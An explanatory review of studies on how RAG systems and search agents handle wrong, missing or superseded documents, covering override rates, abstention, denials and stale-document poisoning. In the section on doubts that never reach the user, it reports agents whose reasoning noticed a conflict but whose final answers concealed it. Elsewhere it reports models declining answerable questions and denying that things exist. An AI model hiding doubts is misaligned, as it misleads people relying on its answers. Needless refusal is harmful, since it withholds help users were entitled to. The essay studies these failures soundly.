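Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions, using search results that gave plausible wrong answers. Of the questions it had answered correctly without search, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the wrong results on 33.3%, Grok 4.6 on 34.9%, GPT-5.4 on 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 40.0%. The problem was therefore not confined to small models, but the sample is too small to rank these four. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5 alone runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, and a question counted if the model answered it correctly just once without search.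 All four models are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

### Is an override always a mistake?

Some overrides are reasonable from the agent's point of view. The altered search results no longer contained the right answer, and anything relevant in them supported the wrong one. By the calculation above, two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time outweigh 90% confidence. A code executor is normally far more reliable than such sources, and the instructions told the agent to use it.

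Altered search results overrode the models' knowledge almost as often for facts that never change (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%). A model that weighed its own knowledge against the source should give up the unchanging facts less readily. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. In the arithmetic test, a reversed sign made the agents wary, but they adopted 56.3% of the small errors when the sign was right.

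How the content reaches the model also matters. Yang and colleagues compared tool results in six of the models with the same kind of content placed directly in the prompt under a "Context" heading, as in a simple RAG system. Override for search content rose from 66.7% with the tool to 78.9% with the content in the prompt, although much of the difference came from Gemma-4-31B. For calculations, it fell from 39.4% to 1.5%. Presentation may not explain all of these differences, because agents with a tool wrote their own queries or code, while those without one had to work from the prompt. The search result is the relevant one for document-based advice, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary RAG is safer than an agent.

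The highest override rate, 91.9% across seven models, came from a test closer to office work. Agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's reading report in which one decisive sentence was false. But without the report, these models answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the "correct" answers that the report displaced were probably guesses. The result is better evidence of how completely an agent depends on a summary of a text it has not read than of whether it follows a document over its own knowledge.

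### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents that followed a wrong result rarely warned the user that they had expected something else. In the search and code tests, Yang and colleagues checked 25,659 final answers that had adopted wrong content, and 4.2% contained a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of such answers in search. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

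The agents' written reasoning shows that many had noticed a problem. In the 355 runs where Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a small calculation error, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time, but none of the final answers warned the user. In search runs where it adopted a plausible wrong answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict about half the time, and one answer in 731 included a warning.

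The count of conflicts is generous because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. There is also much less evidence for commercial models, because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of the reasoning. For GPT-5.4-mini, those summaries mentioned a conflict in 14.6% of the search runs and 4.1% of the code runs. For the Qwen models, though, the share of runs that mention the correct value is hard to dismiss. An operator who received only the final figure would have missed the conflict with the source noted in the model's reasoning, which was the most useful part of its output.

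### Instructions that helped

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. In "Compare", they asked the model to check the result against its own knowledge and the task's requirements. In "Verify", they asked it to look for independent evidence whenever a result conflicted with either. In "Disclose", they asked it to report material disagreements and explain which claim it used.

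| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy with correct results | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Compare lowered adoption of wrong results most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also made agents doubt correct results. In search, nearly all of the resulting loss of accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Yang and colleagues prefer Verify, which reduced adoption with all three tools and left accuracy almost unchanged, although adoption in search was still 70%. Its effect also varied by model. With GPT-5.4-nano, adoption of wrong calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but adoption of wrong search results did not fall.

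The search test probably understates what Verify can do. The researchers also altered the results of follow-up searches, so an agent looking for independent evidence could not find the right answer. In a real collection with one bad document, a second search might well find an accurate one.

In Kraishan's study, a similar instruction to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every call made no difference. The wording may be part of the reason. Verify specifies both what should concern the agent, a conflict with prior knowledge or the task, and how to respond, by framing the search differently or doing the same calculation by another route.

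The tasks differed at least as much. Yang and colleagues used factual questions and sums, which the models could often answer alone. Kraishan's agents managed files, trades and bookings, where the correct value might exist only in the system they were querying, so they often had less to check it against. Kraishan's related explanation is that a general instruction to check becomes less effective when an agent has to spot the error in the middle of a longer plan. Kraishan also measured whether agents noticed errors, while Yang and colleagues measured what ended up in the final answer. Kraishan tried the instruction only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The two studies are compatible, and neither supports relying on a one-line instruction without testing it on the model and task in question.

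### Labels, training and internal signals

Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to the altered search results and told the six models to consider them, but the labels had little effect. Average adoption of the altered results was 70.3% with a "low" reliability label, 74.9% with "high" and 75.4% with no label. Numerical labels had even less effect, with average adoption of 71.5% for a stated reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. When the models were not told to consider the labels, the labels made no reliable difference.

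In the two-option example, lowering the source's reliability from 95% to 10% would reverse the decision. Real questions have many possible answers, so a weak source can still provide the best guess available to a model with no other information. But the model could also abstain or warn the user. The small effect suggests that the models hardly used the reliability information, and that labeling an old revision of a manual may not help much unless the software also acts on the label.

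Further training did not help much. Yang and colleagues tried several common methods on three open models, with a few hundred examples or questions for each, so larger training runs might do better. The largest reduction in adoption of wrong results was 6.1 percentage points, for Gemma-4-31B, but the model's accuracy with correct results also fell by 7.2 points. Only one method lowered adoption in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.7 points. It used pairs of responses to the same wrong result and trained the models to prefer the one that resisted it. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful answers, including some that resisted wrong results, raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

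The models' internal activity looks more promising as a source of warnings. In the arithmetic test, a simple classifier that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) separated correct from altered outputs almost perfectly, even though the model had accepted both. Yang and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction associated with altered outputs. A small push reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of altered outputs from 58% to 45% and left its accuracy with correct outputs at 100%. A push four times as strong cut that accuracy to 10%. In the other two models, pushes in this direction improved accuracy on altered outputs little or not at all, so the signal may be more useful for alerting a person than for correcting the answer.

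## Does the system admit that the documents do not contain the answer?

In the pump example, the limit for hot liquid is on page 41 of revision C, which is missing from the collection. When the operator asks for it, the model might respond in one of three ways:

- **Abstention:** the passages give a limit for normal operation but none for hot liquid.
- **An invented answer:** the limit for hot liquid is 75 °C.
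- **A denial:** this pump has no separate limit for hot liquid.

In a denial, the system concludes that something does not exist because the passages do not mention it. This is easy to mistake for a finding from the manual, and here it could lead the operator to use the normal limit of 85 °C.

### When is the context sufficient?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. The definition does not mention the true answer, so software can apply it without an answer key, but a context can also be sufficient and wrong. For example, Revision B is sufficient context for the operator's original question, even though its limit of 95 °C has been withdrawn.

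The context is sufficient only if the question can be answered from it without guesswork. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It is enough if the context also includes the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To label many cases, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficient context and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The researchers then used the model to sort the questions in three benchmarks. In Musique, which supplies its own passages, 55.4% of questions lacked sufficient context.

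The larger models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well with sufficient context, but without it they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. In other cases, the passages contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from what it had learned in training, or the model could answer without the passages. Software that blocked every answer with insufficient context would therefore discard many correct ones.

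Models also abstained less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context at all makes a model more confident. Part of the fall is desirable, though, because retrieval supplied some of the answers. Every question in the study had a known answer, so the results cannot show what happens when neither the documents nor the model's training data contains the answer.

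### A wiki frozen in March 2025

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) draws its questions from the wiki for the video game Minecraft, which keeps dated revisions of its pages. The retriever could search only 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions about facts on those pages and 300 unanswerable ones about facts from pages created later.

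A language model wrote both the answerable and the unanswerable questions by describing a player's situation from the old pages and then asking about a single fact. A second model checked whether the old pages contained the answer, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They also checked whether any models might have seen the newer pages in training. Without documents, the best score on the unanswerable questions was 19.8%, from GPT-OSS 120B. Its training data ended before any of the newer pages existed, so it was presumably guessing from older game rules.

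One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on this armor until July 2025, and the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B abstained, explaining that the passages listed only those four and that information on whether a copper version existed was needed. Qwen3 32B called copper horse armor "not a recognized item in the game", gave its value as 0 and offered the figure for golden armor instead. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without documents.

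Only a response like Gemma's counted as a correct abstention. A response that said the item did not exist was scored as a denial even if it then guessed a value. An LLM judge classified the responses, and on a sample of 70, its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 96% of the time.

The study tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered without retrieval, after one search that returned five passages, and with repeated search. In repeated search, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds.

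| Average over 40 configurations | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Compared with no search, one search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it in none. Searching repeatedly instead of once significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while adding less than one point of accuracy.

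GPT-OSS 120B went through the whole sequence on a question about the "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. Without documents, it invented three archetypes. After one search, it correctly abstained. After more searching, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same, and described the Magma Cube's three sizes.

### Why might another search hurt?

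The experiment does not establish the causes, so these explanations are interpretation. The first search may help by giving the model something to compare the question with. For example, a list of four kinds of armor that omits copper makes the gap visible, and a model working from memory has no such list.

Further searches may hurt because they bring in more text that almost fits, like the Magma Cube page. Several smaller tests by Thakur and colleagues are consistent with this:

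- In 11 models, a single search that returned ten passages instead of five lowered average correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. Repeated search lowered it to 44.9%.
- Rewording the query and re-sorting the results, which are meant to find closer matches, lowered the average from 54.7% to 49.8%. All 12 models tested moved in that direction, though few of the individual changes were significant.
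- Removing the player's situation from the question, and with it much of the reason to retrieve loosely related pages, raised the average from 50.9% to 57.4%.

The extra step itself may also contribute, because having the model state what is missing and what to search for next presupposes that an answer exists somewhere. The study design cannot separate this effect from that of the added text.

More searching also reduced abstention on a second benchmark. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%. With o4-mini, abstention kept falling as more searches were allowed, while accuracy levelled off after about seven searches.

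In that study, merely having search available lowered abstention, whereas in the Minecraft study the first search raised it. The type of question may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues asked who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, without specifying the country or the US state. A model can detect the problem with these questions without any documents, so a search mainly adds distraction. The Minecraft question about copper armor is sensible, and a model has to search the documents to find that they don't contain the answer.

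A system that searches repeatedly can still decline to answer when the documents do not contain the answer. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe an assistant that searches and reads a research group's own papers over several steps. They asked it 50 questions with the source papers in the collection and again with those papers removed, both times without web access. Running on Qwen3.8-27B, it declined 88.9% of the questions that it had answered correctly before the papers were removed. The figure was 87.5% on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 80.0% on gpt-oss-20b. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 32 questions. The part of the system that reads papers must quote a supporting sentence before it answers, and it can also return "not found". That requirement may matter more than the number of searches, though neither study varied both.

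### Newer models and denials

Larger models answered more of the Minecraft questions correctly, but they were no better at abstaining when the documents did not contain the answer. Correct abstention after one search had a rank correlation of −0.24 with size among the 20 open models and a correlation of −0.16 with release date across all 27 models. Neither is distinguishable from zero. Qwen3.5 27B without thinking had the highest accuracy of any configuration, 77.2%, but abstained on only 36.0% of the unanswerable questions. Gemma 4 31B without thinking abstained on 83.3% of them and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. The commercial models in the study were mostly small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the result may not extend to the strongest models of late 2026.

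The finding on release dates also depends on how the study scores denials. If a denial counts as a correct abstention, newer models do better, with a correlation of +0.47. The Qwen3.5 models rise from 35.1% to 73.9%, while Command A, which rarely denies anything, rises only from 69.7% to 72.0%. The effects of one search and of repeated search remain under this scoring.

For decision support, the strict count seems better than the lenient one, because whoever uses the answer may not know that the model is wrong. Thakur and colleagues make this point about an AI agent acting on the answer, and it also applies to the pump operator, who is asking because they do not know what the manual contains. The lenient count has some merit, since a denial at least shows that the model found nothing, and a player who is holding copper horse armor will know that the model is wrong.

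Thinking made denials more common. Without retrieval, turning it on significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models and raised it in none, and more than half of the lost abstentions became denials. Longer reasoning may lead a model from "I have no record of this" to "this does not exist". The prompt did not state that the game might contain things newer than the model's knowledge. Adding that sentence would be a simple remedy, but Thakur and colleagues have not tested it.

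### Gaps in business documents

Minecraft questions are short and have one answer, whereas requests at work are often longer and come with rules. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 491 real queries from the logs of working RAG systems in fields including energy, medicine, law and finance. They paired the queries with flawed sets of documents to make 983 cases, which experts checked. Each case also had instructions on matters such as the role to adopt and the format to use, and many included a written protocol for handling incomplete or contradictory documents.

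| Flaw in the documents | Cases | What counts as success | Best of 13 models | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 447 | Response follows every instruction | 26.8% (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 12.3% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Missing information | 227 | Model declines to answer | 42.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.6% (Qwen3-30B-Instruct) |
| Contradictory passages | 309 | Model recognizes the conflict | 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 18.5% (GPT-4.1) |

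The result in the first row is less bad than it looks, because the same Qwen3 model followed 83.8% of the individual instructions. At that rate, only about a quarter of responses would follow every instruction if each had seven or eight independent ones.

Failures on missing information are harder to excuse. Even the best model declined fewer than half of the questions that the documents could not support, well below the 56.4% average on the Minecraft questions after one search. The gap is possibly because the Minecraft prompt gave every model a ready-made sentence for declining, while 69 of the business cases with gaps had no protocol. A model asked for a summary or a table can also write something from whatever passages it has.

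Spotting missing information and spotting contradictions appear to be separate skills. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on missing information but tenth on contradictions, at 26.9%.

Written protocols seemed to help much more with recognizing contradictions than with rejecting unanswerable questions. Miao and colleagues compared cases that happened to include a protocol with cases that did not. With a protocol, all 13 models recognized conflicts more often, but only two rejected unanswerable questions significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected them slightly less often, though the difference could be due to chance. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas to recognize a gap the model must judge whether the evidence is sufficient and keep it separate from information in its prior training. This explanation is plausible, but the protocols were not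 assigned at random. Cases with a protocol may have differed in subject or difficulty, so the comparison is weak evidence that adding one would have the same effect.

Whether reasoning makes a model more likely to abstain when the documents lack the answer seems to depend on the model family. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B rejected a larger share of unanswerable questions than the standard version, by 18.1 percentage points. In the Minecraft study, thinking after one search also raised correct abstention in the six Qwen3 models, by an average of 11.6 points, but lowered it by the same amount in the other seven models.

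### Missing passages and misleading ones

An instruction to abstain when the context is insufficient does not apply when a passage gives a wrong answer, because that context is sufficient by definition.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this by giving models the same questions with different sets of passages. Some sets contained the answer, either in full or diluted with irrelevant text. In the "missing" condition, all five passages were on topic but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one of the five was a genuine passage with the answer automatically replaced by a false one of the same type, such as another person's name. The test used three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two standard collections of factual questions.

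Setiawan compared five policies. Three were prompts: one did not mention abstention, one told the model to abstain if the context was insufficient, and one also told it to reason first about whether the context was sufficient. The other two policies had the model answer again from memory, without the documents. One abstained if the two answers disagreed. The other used a separate language model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. Both kept the first answer if the model had low confidence in its answer from memory.

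| Policy | Answered, answer missing | Answered, passage misleading | Answered, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with answer from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

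With the plain instruction, the models almost never answered when the answer was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. In 63% of those answers they repeated the planted falsehood, and in 3% they gave the correct answer. Asking the models to reason before answering made little difference. The two policies that used memory caught many more misleading passages, but they also blocked many good answers. Setiawan presents these two policies as diagnostic tests, not as methods to deploy.

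Setiawan's models were nearly perfect when the answer was missing. They did much better than those in the Minecraft study, even though they are smaller. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Setiawan told the models to use only the context, while Thakur and colleagues let them use their own knowledge as well. When Thakur and colleagues gave six open models a context-only prompt, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of those refusals were what the prompt asked for, because each question came with a single passage, and it was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

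### Declining when the answer is there

Over-abstention is easy to overlook, because a system that declines every question never gives a wrong answer. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured both over-abstention and correct abstention in 15 models. They wrote questions about fictional companies and people so that the models could not answer from training. The documents contained the answer to 54 questions but did not support an answer to another 60, nearly always because the researchers had removed the relevant passages. The models received every question in both Japanese and English.

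Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of correct abstention, 95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English. It also had the highest average rate of over-abstention across the two languages, declining 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% in English, although two smaller models declined more in Japanese. GPT-5 abstained correctly almost as often (90.0% and 93.3%) but over-abstained on only 3.7% and 9.3% of the answerable questions. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on two more questions than GPT-5 but wrongly declined 15 more. Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on both measures, with the lowest rate of correct abstention in Japanese and the second-highest average rate of over-abstention. The models therefore differ in how well they distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, as well as in how readily they abstain.

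Almost every model had trouble with large tables. When Itai and colleagues split a table across several passages and shuffled the passages, models often abstained even though all the data was there. A table of temperature limits that runs over two pages of a pump manual could easily end up split and shuffled in the same way.

Training a model to abstain can make over-abstention much worse. Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. On the Minecraft questions, it abstained correctly 89.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Other models did well on many of the questions it declined. The benchmark did not quite match Trust-Align's training, because it allows models to use their own knowledge and Trust-Align was trained to ignore it.

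Retrieval can have a similar effect without any special training. Fischer and colleagues gave models 199 questions about biology papers, first without documents and then with the five best-matching abstracts from their collection. With the abstracts, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell from 38.7% to 21.1%, and its abstention rate rose from 4.0% to 49.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 12.6%, and it abstained on 74.9% of the questions. The models seem to have abstained because the search missed the right document or the abstract omitted the relevant detail, even on questions they could otherwise have answered correctly from memory. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse, but mostly because it stopped without giving a final answer.

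Whether this is a fault depends on the definition of robustness. Zeng and colleagues' definition requires a model to still give the answers it knows when retrieval fails, but the model was right to decline under von Däniken and colleagues' stricter definition.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

The choice between the two rules depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

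p · 1 − (1 − p) · c

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, that is, when p(1 + c) > c, or

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer is as bad as a correct one is good (c = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is four times as bad (c = 4), the threshold is 80%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers (c = 0), so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

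These costs can reverse the ranking of two systems. The table applies them to the results for Qwen3.8-27B and also includes the full MuninAI agent, which could read whole papers and search the web.

| Qwen3.8-27B with | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score, c = 0 | Average score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 38.7% | 57.3% | 4.0% | 0.39 | −1.90 |
| Five abstracts | 21.1% | 29.1% | 49.8% | 0.21 | −0.95 |
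| Full agent | 87.4% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that simple retrieval is worse than none. The version with abstracts is less accurate, but it also makes about half as many errors, so it scores better once the penalty c for a wrong answer exceeds 0.625. At c = 4, both versions score worse than a system that never answers.

Abstaining can also do harm, because an operator responding to an alarm has to act, and finding the paper manual takes time. If abstaining carries a penalty of a, the threshold for answering falls to (c − a) / (1 + c). With c = 4 and a = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 60% likely to be right.

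Estimating p for a single question is the hard part. Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to combine the label for sufficient context with the model's own estimate that its answer was right. The system answered only when the resulting score exceeded a chosen threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the label made Gemma 27B's answers more than 10% more accurate than using the model's confidence alone, when the system answered only the questions with the highest scores. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the label added nothing. A threshold of 0.8 also makes sense only if answers with a score of 0.8 are right about eight times in ten, and anyone deploying such a system has to check this on their own questions.

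## What happens when a retrieved document is out of date?

A superseded document passes most of the checks that would catch other bad input. For example, a system might retrieve revision B of a pump manual after revision C has replaced it. Revision B is genuine, comes from the manufacturer and answers the operator's question. Its only fault is that it is out of date, and the text rarely shows this because its writers could not know when it would be replaced.

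### Which date matters?

Suppose the manufacturer published revision B in March 2018, put it into effect on 1 June 2018 and replaced it with revision C on 1 February 2024. Revision B then applies to questions about the pump in the period from 1 June 2018 to 31 January 2024. The page may show only the publication date.

A system that treats rules as valid from the day they are published can present a future rule as current. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a very small test in which a system for building regulations made this mistake on one in five questions about dates when it searched the two larger collections. In one case it cited the right 2026 booklet but left out the date the rule would take effect.

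A law can also continue to apply after its repeal. A court hearing a case in 2023 may have to judge a contract from 2016 under a statute repealed in 2021. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), a design for legal databases, therefore records both when each version of a text was formally valid and when it was applicable.

Search software often adds the date on which it collected its copy of a document. This date doesn't show whether the content is current, since the software may collect a page that is already out of date, but it can mislead a model. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, of which the newer was the right one for the question. Each version had its revision date and a collection date. One collection date matched the date in the question, and the other was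 a day later. In five open models, accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower when the older version had the matching date than when the newer version had it, although the texts and revision dates were the same. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped.

The much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia questions, so this confusion may be fading in the strongest models.

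### Outdated documents that replace correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases in which official sources reversed a position: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current answer, the former answer, and a short document supporting each answer.

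Their measure, the poisoning rate, is the override rate for outdated documents:

P = (1 / |E|) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over the questions i in E

E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without documents, and |E| is the number of questions in it. For each question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer after reading the outdated document, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. For example, GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents. After reading one outdated document per question, it got 74 of those 83 wrong, so P = 74/83, or 89%.

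The prompt strongly affected how often an outdated document misled the models. With a neutral prompt, which gave the old recommendation and its year without further instructions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model knew raised these losses to 66% and 75%. The instruction made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none.

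Setiawan's instruction to use only the documents probably helped models abstain when the answer was missing. This kind of instruction could also make models more likely to rely on an outdated document, so it should be tested both with missing answers and with outdated documents.

The next table gives the poisoning rate with the instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
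|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models did worse than their smaller versions in medicine but better in software. GPT-5.5 did much better outside medicine, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

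When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical document with its current counterpart, no correct answer became wrong, and the six open models tested corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier errors. Current documents matter most for recent changes. Without documents, all 12 models did well on medical reversals that were years old, but accuracy on recent ones ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

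The high rates are partly due to the artificial set-up. Each "document" was a single statement of a recommended action with a year, whereas a real guideline has an edition number, references and other clues to its age. In the tests behind the table, the prompt also labelled the outdated document "most current". In a separate comparison, this label made no detectable difference when the model was told to follow the document, but without that instruction the label raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 37% to 61%. The GPT-5.5 figures are reported with the results for prompts that included the instruction, so 89% is probably not its rate under a neutral prompt.

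### The same document on two dates

In the poisoning test, the outdated and current documents make different recommendations, so a model might find one more convincing regardless of its date. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a clear end date and kept the old document, the question and the answer options the same. They changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, setting it before or after the document was replaced.

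The applicability gap measures how far a model adapts:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. The gap is R while the document is valid minus R after it goes out of date. It is 1 for a model that always gives the old answer while the document is valid and never afterwards, and 0 for a model that ignores the date.

Each question came in three versions. One gave only the dates, and the other two also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

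| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated the end of validity, it switched in all 50. The smaller models improved much less.

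If the prompt gives only the dates of the document (2016) and the question (2024), a model must have learned in training that the guidance changed in between. If the prompt also states that the guidance ended in 2021, the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment therefore shows that the larger models can apply an end date when given one, but not whether they failed without it because they had not learned the date or because they did not use it. For a plant's own manual, the first explanation is probably the right one, since the model is unlikely to have seen the plant's revision history in training.

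Ahmed and colleagues also examined the activations of the two larger models. They took two prompts that differed only in the date of the question, one from before the replacement and one from after, and copied the model's activations for the earlier date into its processing of the later prompt. This moved the model's preference back toward the old answer about as much as editing the date itself. Copying the activations for the document's date had almost no effect.

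Swapping the activations at the model's first layer is nearly the same as changing the date in the prompt, so this result is unsurprising there. The more informative finding is that the components that carry the date's influence to the answer also help with ordinary date comparisons and with judging whether a number exceeds a threshold. The models seem to treat validity as a general comparison, which requires a second date. This part of the study used only 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly.

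### Do models know when medical guidance changed?

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could supply the missing dates themselves. The researchers compared successive versions of medical guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, the former one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

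Without documents, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the former one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines have had more time to accumulate citations and discussion for a model to learn from. If so, the official cut-off date is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular recommendation.

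When a question asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on questions about the current version.

In a second test, the models were asked whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. The correct pattern was to accept the old one until the guideline changed and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models in none. GPT-5's answers switched back and forth between years in 78% of cases. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/55, so the test probably covered only 55 guideline changes, but the failure is far too common to be due to chance.

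Search tools helped somewhat. With ToolUniverse, the collection of biomedical tools that Singh and colleagues audited, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 51.9% on the earlier versions and from 79.7% to 85.3% on the current ones. With Biomni, another agent system, GPT-5's accuracy on current versions fell by about three percentage points. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, which may have led it away from the answer.

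These results make it more likely that the models in the fixed-document experiment lacked the dates they needed. But Ahmed and colleagues tested different models, so this evidence is indirect.

### Noticing the problem and following the document anyway

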